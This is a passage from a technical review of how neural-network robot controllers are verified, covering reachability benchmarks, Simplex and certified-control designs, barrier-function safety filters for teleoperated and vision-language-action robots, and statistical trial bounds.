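| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
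| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller start, 227 s | undecided | – | – |

The most impressive result is for a quadrotor whose state consists of 12 numbers for position, velocity, tilt and rotation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons controls it ten times a second. The quadrotor must climb to a set altitude and stay within 6% of it. CROWN-Reach needed about 100 times as long as CORA and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. An undecided result may therefore be due more to the choice of tool than to the quality of the controller.

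In spacecraft docking, a craft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulations looked safe, but the reachable set computed by CORA "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement. The starting set probably also contributes. At its worst corner, the craft begins at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure error of 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove safety after the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a much larger margin below the limit.

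Error accumulates in the analysis of cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. The network decides every 0.02 s and the requirement extends to 10 s, so the analysis must cover 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA completed it only with each range of starting values reduced to 40% of its original width. Because there are four state variables, this leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

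On the single pendulum benchmark, the result depends on the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a controller that decides every 0.05 s meets its requirement. Immrax can only analyse networks that respond continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the requirement. A proof for one control period therefore doesn't carry over to another, even a shorter one. On the attitude control benchmark, immrax's result is unclear because the results table lists a violation but the accompanying text reports a proof.

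The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and so were nearly all the verdicts. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two networks of the same size that steer a simple robot around an obstacle. The developers trained the first with standard reinforcement learning and the second on sets of states instead of single points, so that it learned to respond similarly across each set. CORA's computing time fell from 412 s for the first network to 2.3 s for the second, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach could prove safety only for the second network.

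A network labelled robust still needs to be analysed together with the robot it controls. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools found that the "more robust" controller violates its requirement. That requirement is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller, so the result doesn't show which of the two is more robust.

Training can also use the reachable set directly. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that changes the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, computes the reachable set each time, and measures its distance from the unsafe region and the goal. The program then adjusts the parameters to move the set away from the unsafe region and toward the goal. The tests covered only small systems, such as a cruise control, and the repeated reachability calculations would be very slow for a large network.

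Shen and Chou avoid much of this difficulty by making the calculation differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how each parameter affects the size of the reachable set. They penalise large sets during training and use the same calculation to plan the robot's movements. Their tests include a quadrotor and a physical robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Where no adequate equations of motion exist, a second network can learn to predict the motion. The guarantee then applies to the predictions, within an assumed bound on the disturbance, and the real object may behave differently.

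### A pilot inside the proof

One ARCH-COMP benchmark includes a pilot and a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory issues a new advisory, such as "do not descend". The pilot then chooses a vertical acceleration, usually from three permitted values.

The aircraft starts out descending towards another one 129 to 133 ft below it. The vertical gap must exceed 100 ft at each of the next ten seconds, whatever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. The other aircraft is still at least 15 s away horizontally, so a violation isn't yet a near miss. Because some tools can't efficiently cover every choice, the organisers allow them to assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest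 together.

| Initial climb rate | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | proved safe | proved safe |
| −22.5 ft/s | proved safe | violation |
| −25.5 ft/s | violation | violation |
| −28.5 ft/s | violation | violation |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. At −22.5 ft/s, the verdict depends entirely on the pilot's response, and a small difference is enough to change it. If the networks keep issuing "do not descend", a pilot who obeys can accelerate upward at about 8.1, 9.4 or 10.7 ft/s². Starting from 129 ft, the middle acceleration keeps the gap at 102.8 ft or more, while the weakest lets it shrink to 97.7 ft.

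Even the worst-response result doesn't cover every pilot. The strategy picks the most harmful acceleration each second, but a different sequence might lead the networks to give worse advice later. The result also doesn't cover a pilot who responds late. At −19.5 ft/s, which is safe under both strategies, a pilot who starts 129 ft from the other aircraft and keeps descending at the same rate for one second will come within 92 ft of it, even if the pilot then applies the strongest upward acceleration that any advisory permits. For a remote pilot, the link delay would add to the reaction time.

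### Which operator to assume

A remote operator can enter the analysis in the same way, as a set of possible commands at every step. The difficulty is choosing the set. Return to the network that steers the instrument, and let the operator add up to $w$ mm/s towards the wall. The network stops advancing at a resting distance $r$, and inside it pushes back with 5 mm/s per millimetre. A steady push by the operator therefore moves the instrument $w/5$ mm closer than $r$, so the 1 mm limit requires

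$$r \ge 1 + \frac{w}{5}.$$

A resting distance of 1.2 mm is enough if the operator never pushes at more than 1 mm/s. An operator who pushed at 5 mm/s would bring the instrument to 0.2 mm from the wall, and the proof would not apply. Covering every push up to the full 20 mm/s requires a resting distance of 5 mm, but a surgeon who wanted to work 1.5 mm from the wall would then have to push at 17.5 mm/s just to hold the instrument in place.

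The designer can therefore assume a well-behaved operator, which may be false, or allow any command and accept a bound that may rule out useful work. A probabilistic operator model, like that of Jansen and colleagues, is a compromise, but it also rests on an assumption about the operator. Software on the robot could instead limit the operator's contribution to 1 mm/s near the wall. This would guarantee that the narrow assumption holds, but it would give the surgeon less control where precise control matters most.

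### Adding a camera

All the ARCH-COMP networks receive the robot's state directly. For a robot that relies on a camera, researchers can replace the camera with an image generator, as in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brake 20 times a second. The team divided the starting conditions, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car would stop in time from each one.

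The analysis used an existing generator of greyscale images and settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, whereas an earlier method had left 38% undecided. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run in each of the others. Most of those failures are not the controller's fault, because the benchmark's braking figures imply that even full braking from the first moment can't prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states.

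For colour images, the team trained a generator whose inputs include physical conditions such as lighting, each with a permitted range, so a proof covers every condition in those ranges. They settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours, but had to replace the original distance estimator, which uses attention, with a simpler convolutional network. In a separate test with a limit of about ten hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size, but the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

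In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a generator that returns exactly one image for each state. They argue that the random inputs of other generators have no physical meaning and make the analysis cover images no camera would produce. In four simulated tasks, their bounds on the robustness margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those obtained with a random-input generator. However, the analysis no longer covers changes in lighting or weather.

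As with the taxiing benchmark, both proofs cover only generated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator's images match the camera's, and they trained the generator on simulated frames. A similar proof for a surgical robot would depend on how well the generator reproduced blood, smoke and moving tissue.

### Contact, link delay and large models

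Contact is hard to analyse because a tiny difference in position can decide whether an object moves. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) replaces this abrupt change with a smooth approximation, calculates a bound on the approximation's error, and includes that error in the reachable set. Li and Chou tested the method on tasks including pushing objects and turning a cube in a robot hand. The controllers are simple feedback formulas rather than neural networks, and the method assumes slow motion. The proof of the error bound also requires that separate contacts don't affect one another. The examples don't fully meet this condition, so Li and Chou rely on a numerical check that the bound still holds.

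In the instrument example, a delay of one control period is enough to cause a collision. From 5 mm, the first command is 20 mm/s. If the robot repeats that command once and then stays one command behind, its distances from the wall are 5, 3, 1 and 0 mm. Without the delay, it never crosses the 1 mm limit. If the delay varied, the analysis would have to allow for every command that might still be in effect, which would widen the enclosure at each step.

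*Where to Put Safety?* (2026) offers a way to limit this growth, though for a safety filter rather than a neural controller. It splits the latency into a known constant part and an unknown but bounded remainder. A predictor compensates for the constant part by calculating where the robot will be when the command takes effect. In a reachability analysis, the enclosure would then have to cover the remainder and any prediction errors.

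Exhaustive analysis is furthest from feasible for large models. The ARCH-COMP networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so they are far smaller than a VLA. With the divided design of Corsi and colleagues, the analysis could cover only the safety module and the robot's motion. But a summary that can take any value is like an operator who can give any command, so the resulting bound could be just as restrictive.

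## Experiments with run-time safety filters

No tool can analyse a whole VLA together with the robot it controls. Many engineers therefore leave the large model unverified and add a safety filter, which is software that checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks any that would lead to a violation. The proof then has to cover only the filter and the robot's motion. FEARL's shield is one such filter.

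### The Simplex design

The Simplex design has a main controller, which may be complex and unverified, and a simple, trusted fallback controller. A switching rule determines which one drives the robot. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains how a designer chooses the rule. The designer first identifies a safe region of states that excludes outcomes such as collisions, then a smaller recovery region within it, from which the fallback can always keep the robot safe. The main controller operates inside the recovery region, and the fallback takes over at its boundary. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

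For the example instrument, the fallback is the brake, and the recovery region is the set of states that satisfy the invariant from the braking proof. The switching rule is the stopping condition, which allows for latency.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved at NASA that the design works in general. They wrote it as a hybrid program, in the same notation as the braking proof:

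$$\big((?M;\ \textit{main}_\tau)\ \cup\ (?\neg M;\ \textit{fallback})\big)^*$$

$M$ is the switching test, and $\textit{main}_\tau$ means that the main controller runs while a monitor repeats the test at least every τ seconds. Let $S$ be the safety requirement and $G$ a condition under which the fallback can take over. The system always satisfies $S$ if an engineer can prove three things:

1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
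2. From any safe state, every monitored run of the main controller preserves $S$ and ends with $M$ or $G$ true.
3. From any state where $G$ holds, the fallback preserves $S$ however long it runs.

A theorem prover checked this rule, so an engineer only has to prove that a particular robot meets the three conditions. The proof treats the main controller as a black box, although the drone examples assume a speed limit. A second version of the rule lets the main controller resume once the danger has passed. NASA gives guidance on such designs, as does the standards body ASTM in its standard F3269.

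In one example, two drones fly towards each other between tall buildings, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. If $D$ is the required separation, $V$ the top speed of each drone and $A$ the sideways acceleration, the fallback must take over at a distance of

$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A}\right).$$

The square root is the time needed to move sideways by $D$. With a separation of 20 m, a top speed of 10 m/s, an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a check every 0.5 s, the distance is 110 m. If the monitor ran at a ground station and latency added 0.2 s, the distance would be 114 m.

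Another example, a drone following a leader, shows why engineers should take such conditions from the machine-checked files and not from the article. For a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and a check every second, the printed formula puts the switch 7.5 m before the minimum gap, but the follower can close 10 m before the next check and could be too close by then. The formula is probably a misprint, because a theorem prover should have rejected it.

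### Certified control

The switching rule depends on the positions of obstacles. In the usual Simplex design, perception software outside the fallback supplies these positions. Jackson and colleagues point out that this software therefore belongs to the trusted base, the set of components whose failure can make the system unsafe. Verifying the fallback leaves perception unverified, although in a self-driving car perception is more complicated and more error-prone than control.

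Jackson and colleagues argue that giving a car's monitor its own, simpler perception doesn't work, because such a monitor can't be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and still prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from obstacles, and software that tells them apart is probably too complex to verify. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the laser points are close, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would make the car brake for snow on an empty road.

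In certified control, the main controller must supply evidence that its action is safe. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as "the nearest obstacle is at least 30 m away". The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't forge them. A laser reflection from 40 m away is evidence that nothing blocked the beam before that point. If enough such readings cover the path ahead, it can't contain an obstacle above a certain size. The monitor checks the signatures, the distances and the coverage. It doesn't need to recognise snow, because the controller has already selected the beams that passed between the flakes.

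This approach works because checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The controller can use any learned component to choose the readings, because a mistake only leads to a rejected certificate. Jackson and colleagues built a version for a race car with a laser scanner and formally verified the certificate check. Missing readings count against the controller because they leave a gap in the coverage, whereas FEARL's software treats them as open space.

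The sensor remains in the trusted base. If a laser beam passes through a glass door and reflects off the wall behind it, the certificate will be wrong even though its readings are authentic. A remote robot's monitor would also have to check the age of the readings, because an old scan's signature remains valid. Surgery is harder still, because an endoscope image doesn't directly measure free space. Jackson and colleagues also describe certificates for camera-based lane-following but had not formally verified them.

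### The barrier condition

Simplex either leaves a command alone or hands control to the fallback. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\lambda h.$$

The gain λ is a positive constant. In the worst case, $h$ falls exactly at the permitted rate, and then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$. This expression gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the requested one that satisfies the condition:

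$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{requested}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\lambda h(x).$$

For many robots, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, and a standard solver can find the answer within milliseconds.

For the instrument, let $h = d - 1$ and assume that it obeys speed commands at once. Since $d$ falls at the rate $v$, the condition becomes

$$v \le \lambda(d - 1).$$

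If latency is ignored, the filter permits the instrument to approach at 15 mm/s when it is 4 mm from the wall and the gain is 5 per second. When the filter runs on the robot, the instrument can travel another 0.2 mm before the filtered command takes effect, so the filter should use a distance of 3.8 mm, which reduces the permitted speed to 14 mm/s. A filter on the operator's side has to subtract 4 mm, so it can't permit any approach because the instrument may already be touching the wall.

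| Measured distance | Permitted approach, filter on the robot | Permitted approach, filter on the operator's side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 20 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
| 6 mm | 20 mm/s | 5 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 14 mm/s | none |
| 2 mm | 4 mm/s | none |

A surgeon working 4 mm from a vessel could therefore use the filter on the robot but not the one at the console. A predictor like the one in *Where to Put Safety?* could improve the console filter, because the filter would then need to subtract only the prediction error.

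No real instrument changes speed instantly, so the gain can't be arbitrarily high. An instrument that follows the limit decelerates at $\lambda v$, which is 100 mm/s² at the full speed of 20 mm/s with a gain of 5 per second. The brake can deliver 200 mm/s². With a gain above 10 per second, the filter would require more deceleration at full speed than the brake can deliver, and the guarantee would fail.

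### Filtering over an imperfect network

Periotto, Ferizbegovic and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-CBF with Adaptive Safety Margins for Safety-critical Teleoperation over Imperfect Network Connections*, built and tested a filter on the operator's side. It predicts the robot's position from a motion model and an estimate of the delay. A model predictive controller then plans ten steps of 0.1 s each, staying as close as it can to the velocity the operator requested. Each step must satisfy a version of the barrier condition for separate time steps:

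$$h(x_{k+1}) - \sigma_k \ge \omega_k(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Without the extra terms, $h$ may halve in each step, which is roughly a gain of 5 per second. The variable $\omega_k \ge 0$ lets the optimiser change this rate if it would otherwise find no solution. The margin $\sigma_k$ grows with the delay:

$$\sigma_k = \|v_k\|\,\bar T_k + v_{\max}\, s_k.$$

Here $\bar T_k$ is the recent average round-trip time and $s_k$ is its standard deviation. A slow robot on a steady link gets a small margin, so the filter interferes less than a filter designed for the worst possible delay.

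The team simulated a box flying between obstacles in ten tasks, with and without the margin.

| Simulated delay | Tasks completed with margin | Tasks completed without margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 50 ms on average, standard deviation 20 ms | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Evenly spread from 50 to 200 ms | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Constant 200 ms | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Periotto and colleagues attribute the failure that occurred without network delay to the optimiser's computation time. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. A UR5 industrial arm also completed one task safely with network delays recorded between Lund and Stockholm, which averaged only 11.6 ms. In all these tests, a script gave the commands, heading for the next target and ignoring obstacles, so the results don't show how a person would react to the filter.

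The margin doesn't guarantee safety, because at top speed it covers only the average delay plus one standard deviation, and about 16% of normally distributed delays exceed that. Its relative size also depends on the units, because $h$ is a difference of squared distances while $\sigma_k$ is a distance. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies $h$ by 10,000 but $\sigma_k$ by only 100, so the margin for the same delay becomes a hundred times smaller relative to $h$. The tests didn't include packet loss or moving obstacles, which Periotto and colleagues leave for later work.

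### Filters for vision-language-action models

In the network tests, the filter had the obstacles' positions. A robot with a VLA usually works in scenes that nobody has measured, so its filter has to locate the obstacles. VLSA, which Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this when a task begins. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to name an object that the robot should not disturb. A detector finds that object in the camera images, and software uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier function measures the distance between the two ellipsoids.

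VLSA protects only the end of the arm, and its hazard ellipsoid stays where it was at the start. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the design with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. To follow a moving hazard, the software tracks points on it in the camera image and updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second. The barrier calculation takes about 2 ms on a laptop processor, compared with 177 ms for each call to the VLA, so the filter can check every command on the robot itself without depending on the network.

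Agarwal compared the two filters in simulation, without an operator, using π0.5, a VLA from the firm Physical Intelligence. The table gives averages over six conditions, one with a stationary hazard and five in which the hazard moved in different ways.

| Filter | Episodes with a collision | Episodes with actual contact | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
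| VLSA | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Multi-link | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The benchmark counts a collision when the hazard moves more than 1 mm, even if the arm didn't touch it. By either measure, both filters helped a great deal, and the multi-link filter did better. Its lead over VLSA in tasks completed without a collision was not statistically significant. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the multi-link filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

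A collision rate of 27% is far from the mathematical guarantee. In the condition where the hazard moved farthest, Agarwal replaced the camera estimates with the hazard's exact shape and position. Collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so perception errors explain a small part of the remaining failures. The other possible causes are in the filter itself. It has no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm, only approximates how the forearm moves, and does not account for the hazard's speed. When it finds no command that satisfies every constraint, it executes the VLA's original command. The results don't separate these causes, but each breaks an assumption of the barrier proof.

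### Corrections outside the training data

A filter can keep the arm away from an obstacle but cause the task to fail. A VLA learns from demonstrations, so its actions are most reliable in situations that resemble them. Suppose the arm moves a sponge straight to a basket in every demonstration. If a filter pushes the arm to the left of an obstacle, the cameras show a scene that was in none of the demonstrations. The VLA may then steer back towards the obstacle or stop making progress. It also plans actions in batches, so when the filter changes the arm's path, the remaining actions in the batch are still those planned for the original path.

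*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) measured this effect on a physical Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter followed the VLSA design. The team trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 teleoperated demonstrations per task. For each policy, 50 of these were ordinary demonstrations and the other 150 were of the kind given in the table. Each figure is the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

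| Additional demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | no | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths | yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot collided in every run without the filter and in none of the 240 runs with it. With ordinary training, however, the filter almost eliminated π0.5's ability to do the tasks. Training on the same number of more varied demonstrations restored that ability, even when the demonstrations contained no obstacle to avoid. The filter had little effect on how well GR00T did the sponge task.

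Varied training doesn't replace the filter. Without the filter, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs, and in 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues also prove that added demonstrations help cover the situations a filter creates if they are closer to those situations than the ordinary demonstrations are. This result follows almost directly from their definition of distance, and an engineer can't check the condition before deployment because the filtered behaviour is not yet known.

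These collision results look much better than Agarwal's, although the filters have the same origin. Huang and colleagues mostly used one stationary obstacle in a simple scene, and they judged collisions by observation rather than by a 1 mm displacement. With either filter, a remote operator supervising a VLA can expect it to get stuck more often after a correction. Finding out how people react when a filter changes their own commands requires operator studies such as BarrierIK.

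### A supervisor that also checks the goal

A barrier filter looks for a command that is safe now but doesn't check whether the robot can still finish its task. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, October 2026) presents a supervisor that checks both. It works with learned motions, such as the path of a handwritten letter, and not with a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

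The software first divides all possible positions and velocities of the robot's tip into cells. For each cell and each permitted acceleration, it computes all the cells the robot might enter next, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. It then finds the winning set, which is the set of cells from which some choice of accelerations is certain to reach the goal without hitting anything. While the robot moves, the supervisor checks whether the ordinary controller's next command would keep the robot in the winning set. If not, the supervisor picks a safe acceleration from a stored table, preferring one that stays close to the learned path.

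In 300 simulated trials, Kumar and colleagues compared the supervisor with a barrier filter that also steers towards the goal.

| Result | Supervisor | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Collision | 0% | 18.0% |
| Acceleration limit exceeded | 0% | 43.3% |
| Returned to the learned path | 93.3% | 53.3% |

Only 217 trials contained an obstacle, so with the barrier filter the robot collided in about a quarter of the trials where it could. These collisions don't contradict the barrier theorem, because the team had let the filter relax its constraints so that it would always find a command. The team also used published settings without tuning them for these tasks. The comparison of accelerations also favours the supervisor, because the barrier filter controlled velocity and didn't command acceleration directly. The supervisor's 13 failures came mainly from timeouts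 and joint limits. Its model contains only the tip of the robot, so it can't predict that a joint will reach the end of its range.

The table of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Motion in a plane requires four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. With 50 cells along each, the table has 6.25 million cells. The same resolution in three-dimensional space would require 15.6 billion. To handle moving obstacles, the software recalculates the plan during the task, each time covering only a limited period ahead. If it finds no safe plan, it may apply the ordinary controller's command without any guarantee of safety.

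The supervisor also ran on a physical Franka arm while people pushed the arm off its path. The arm recovered and stopped within the permitted 10 mm of the goal. However, the obstacle in that test existed only in software, so the supervisor did not have to detect it with a camera.

### When the filter's view is wrong

Like the braking proof, a filter proof no longer holds if the distance estimate is wrong. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from the measured distance. For an error of up to 0.7 mm, that reduces the permitted speed at a reading of 4 mm from 14 to 10.5 mm/s.

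Movement of the wall causes a similar problem. If the wall approaches at 5 mm/s and the filter treats it as stationary, the filter will command a retreat, but too slowly at first. The instrument ends up retreating at the wall's speed, only 0.2 mm away from it. The filter can prevent this by including the wall's speed in the barrier condition, but then it has to measure that speed too.

Subtracting the largest error works only if that error has a known bound. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the median error in the position of the fitted ellipsoid was 20.8 mm. Errors of this size reduced protection only slightly in those tests. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the team deliberately shifted the ellipsoid by 25 mm, and 73% when they shifted it by 50 mm. A few centimetres of extra clearance is acceptable for a robot arm clearing a table but not for a surgical instrument.

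Some errors cannot be usefully measured by size. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter applied its constraints to the wrong object. These mistakes were not visible in the average collision rate. A remote operator could mark the hazard on the screen instead, which would remove the naming step but not errors in depth or tracking. The operator would also be marking an image that is already out of date.

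Of the designs here, certified control answers this objection most directly, because a wrong interpretation can't pass the check without supporting sensor data. However, it needs a sensor whose readings are direct evidence. Most of the VLA filters instead include a detector and a vision-language model in the trusted base, both learned components with no proof of correctness. These filters are still useful, as the collision rates show, but their proofs cover only the calculation that follows perception.

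### When there is no safe stop

The third condition in NASA's rule requires a fallback that keeps the robot safe for as long as it runs. Stopping meets this condition for an instrument in open space, but it may not for a needle halfway through tissue.

If the robot holds the needle rigidly while the patient breathes, the tissue moves against it and may tear. Pulling a curved needle straight back can also tear the wound, and letting go leaves a loose needle in the patient. The barrier condition doesn't account for these hazards when it describes only a fixed region of space. A robot that stands still inside that region keeps $h$ constant, so the filter always classifies stopping as safe.

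*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a suturing system with two safeguards. Several networks, trained separately on about 100 simulated needle insertions, each propose a movement, and the robot follows the average. If the proposals differ much more than they did in familiar situations, the software treats the situation as unfamiliar and returns control to the surgeon. The second safeguard is a barrier filter that keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the stitch once the needle has entered it, which is meant to stop the robot from pulling the needle out violently.

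The tests took place in a simulator. The networks disagreed strongly when the team moved the camera to a poor angle or shifted the artificial tissue after the needle had entered. Detection was slower when the needle fell. In the example shown, the needle dropped at step 8 but the alarm came only at step 30, probably because the tissue or the instrument hid most of the needle. The alarm test uses a significance level of 5%, so if it works as designed, about one in twenty predictions in ordinary situations will trigger a false alarm. This could mean several needless handovers during an operation.

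Neither safeguard controlled the robot in these tests. Empleo and colleagues displayed the alarms but let the networks continue. They applied the barrier filter afterwards to a recorded movement, because the simulator couldn't run the necessary speed controller more than once per second. In that calculation, the filter kept the needle tip inside the ellipsoid when the recorded movement would have taken it outside. But the ellipsoid was hand-set, and it would protect real tissue only if it moved with the tissue.

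Handing control back to the surgeon is a reasonable fallback when the surgeon is beside the patient, but in remote surgery it depends on the communication link. If the link has failed, or its latency is too high for the surgeon to follow the tissue, the surgeon can't take over. A team at the bedside could, but the needle would remain in the tissue until they did.

Applied strictly, the Simplex rule would let the robot start a stitch only if some fallback controller could handle every state along the way. One candidate would hold the needle loosely enough to move with the tissue until help arrives. Another would finish the stitch by itself, but it would have to find the needle, follow the moving tissue and control the force, which are the same difficult tasks that led engineers to use a learned controller.

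## Monitors and trials with statistical guarantees

A controller able to finish a stitch by itself would almost certainly be a learned network too large to analyze exhaustively. Engineers can still test it as a black box by running it many times, recording what the robot does, and calculating what those runs imply about later ones. The calculation is the same for a network of any size, and it covers the camera and motors as well as the software.

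### Trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in every run, independently of the other runs. The probability of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we find the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A robot with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

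| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 18 | above 15.3% |
| 240 | above 1.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 3 million | above one in a million |

The first row is the hardware test of FEARL, whose shielded robot never collided in 18 runs. The second is the filter test of Huang and colleagues, whose runs can be treated as a single series only if the collision rate was the same for both models, both tasks and every kind of training. The last row matters because machinery safety standards set limits of about that order per hour of use. If a run takes one minute, one robot would need 5.7 years of continuous work to complete three million runs. A hundred robots could finish in three weeks, but the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

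Even a good robot can fail this test. A robot whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. At a rate of one in ten million, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. After one failure, the engineer needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure, to reach the same bound.

Trials of a remotely operated robot can easily violate the assumption of independence. Suppose one operator in ten has a habit that causes a failure in every run, and the others never cause one, so the true failure rate is 10%. For failures that depend on the operator, a trial with five operators and 20 runs each has a sample size of five. It has a 59% chance of including no operators with the habit, in which case its 100 runs without a failure would seem to exclude any failure rate above 3%.

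### Sampling in simulation

Simulated runs take far fewer resources than physical ones. In statistical model checking, a program simulates randomly drawn scenarios until it can bound the probability of a violation. If there are no violations, 299 runs are enough to exclude a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, make this check part of training:

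1. From a simplified linear model of the robot, they calculate a small region of starting states in which a safe controller exists.
2. They train a network on a limited set of scenarios. Each consists of a starting state in the region and a sequence of disturbances.
3. They sample new scenarios. If the robot breaks a safety limit or performs worse than claimed in one of them, that scenario joins the training set and training resumes.
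4. If sampling finds no violation, they enlarge the region and repeat the process.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes, so they depend heavily on the number of dimensions. A cart-pole has four state variables. If the quadrotor has 12, as in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, both results correspond to regions about 57% wider in each direction. The gain is useful, but the certificate is weaker because it permits a small share of unsafe scenarios.

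The bound applies to simulated scenarios of limited duration, drawn in the same way as the samples, with starting states spread evenly over the region. A physical robot may start most often in a part of the region where the controller is weak. Curcio and colleagues also tested the controllers on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor, with and without disturbances. Their controllers outperformed the alternatives, and those verified for larger regions did better than those from the first stage. This is good evidence that the size of the verified region helps predict performance on hardware, but the probability bound still applies only to the simulator. A bound for the hardware would need its own series of runs without failure.

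An engineer who retrains and retests a controller until it passes also has to divide the permitted risk among the attempts, because each attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. With a 5% risk per attempt, the overall risk over 20 attempts could be as high as 64%.

### Checking recorded runs against rules

An outside assessor may have only recordings of what the robot did, without access to the network or the simulator's equations. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this case. A regulator writes STL rules, computes the robustness margin of each recorded run and reports three numbers per rule: the overall margin, the worst margin and the average margin of the runs that violated the rule. The developer then changes the training rewards and submits a new controller.

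The team tried this on a driving policy for the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Neither had a remote operator. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Worst margin before | Worst margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
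| Game: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
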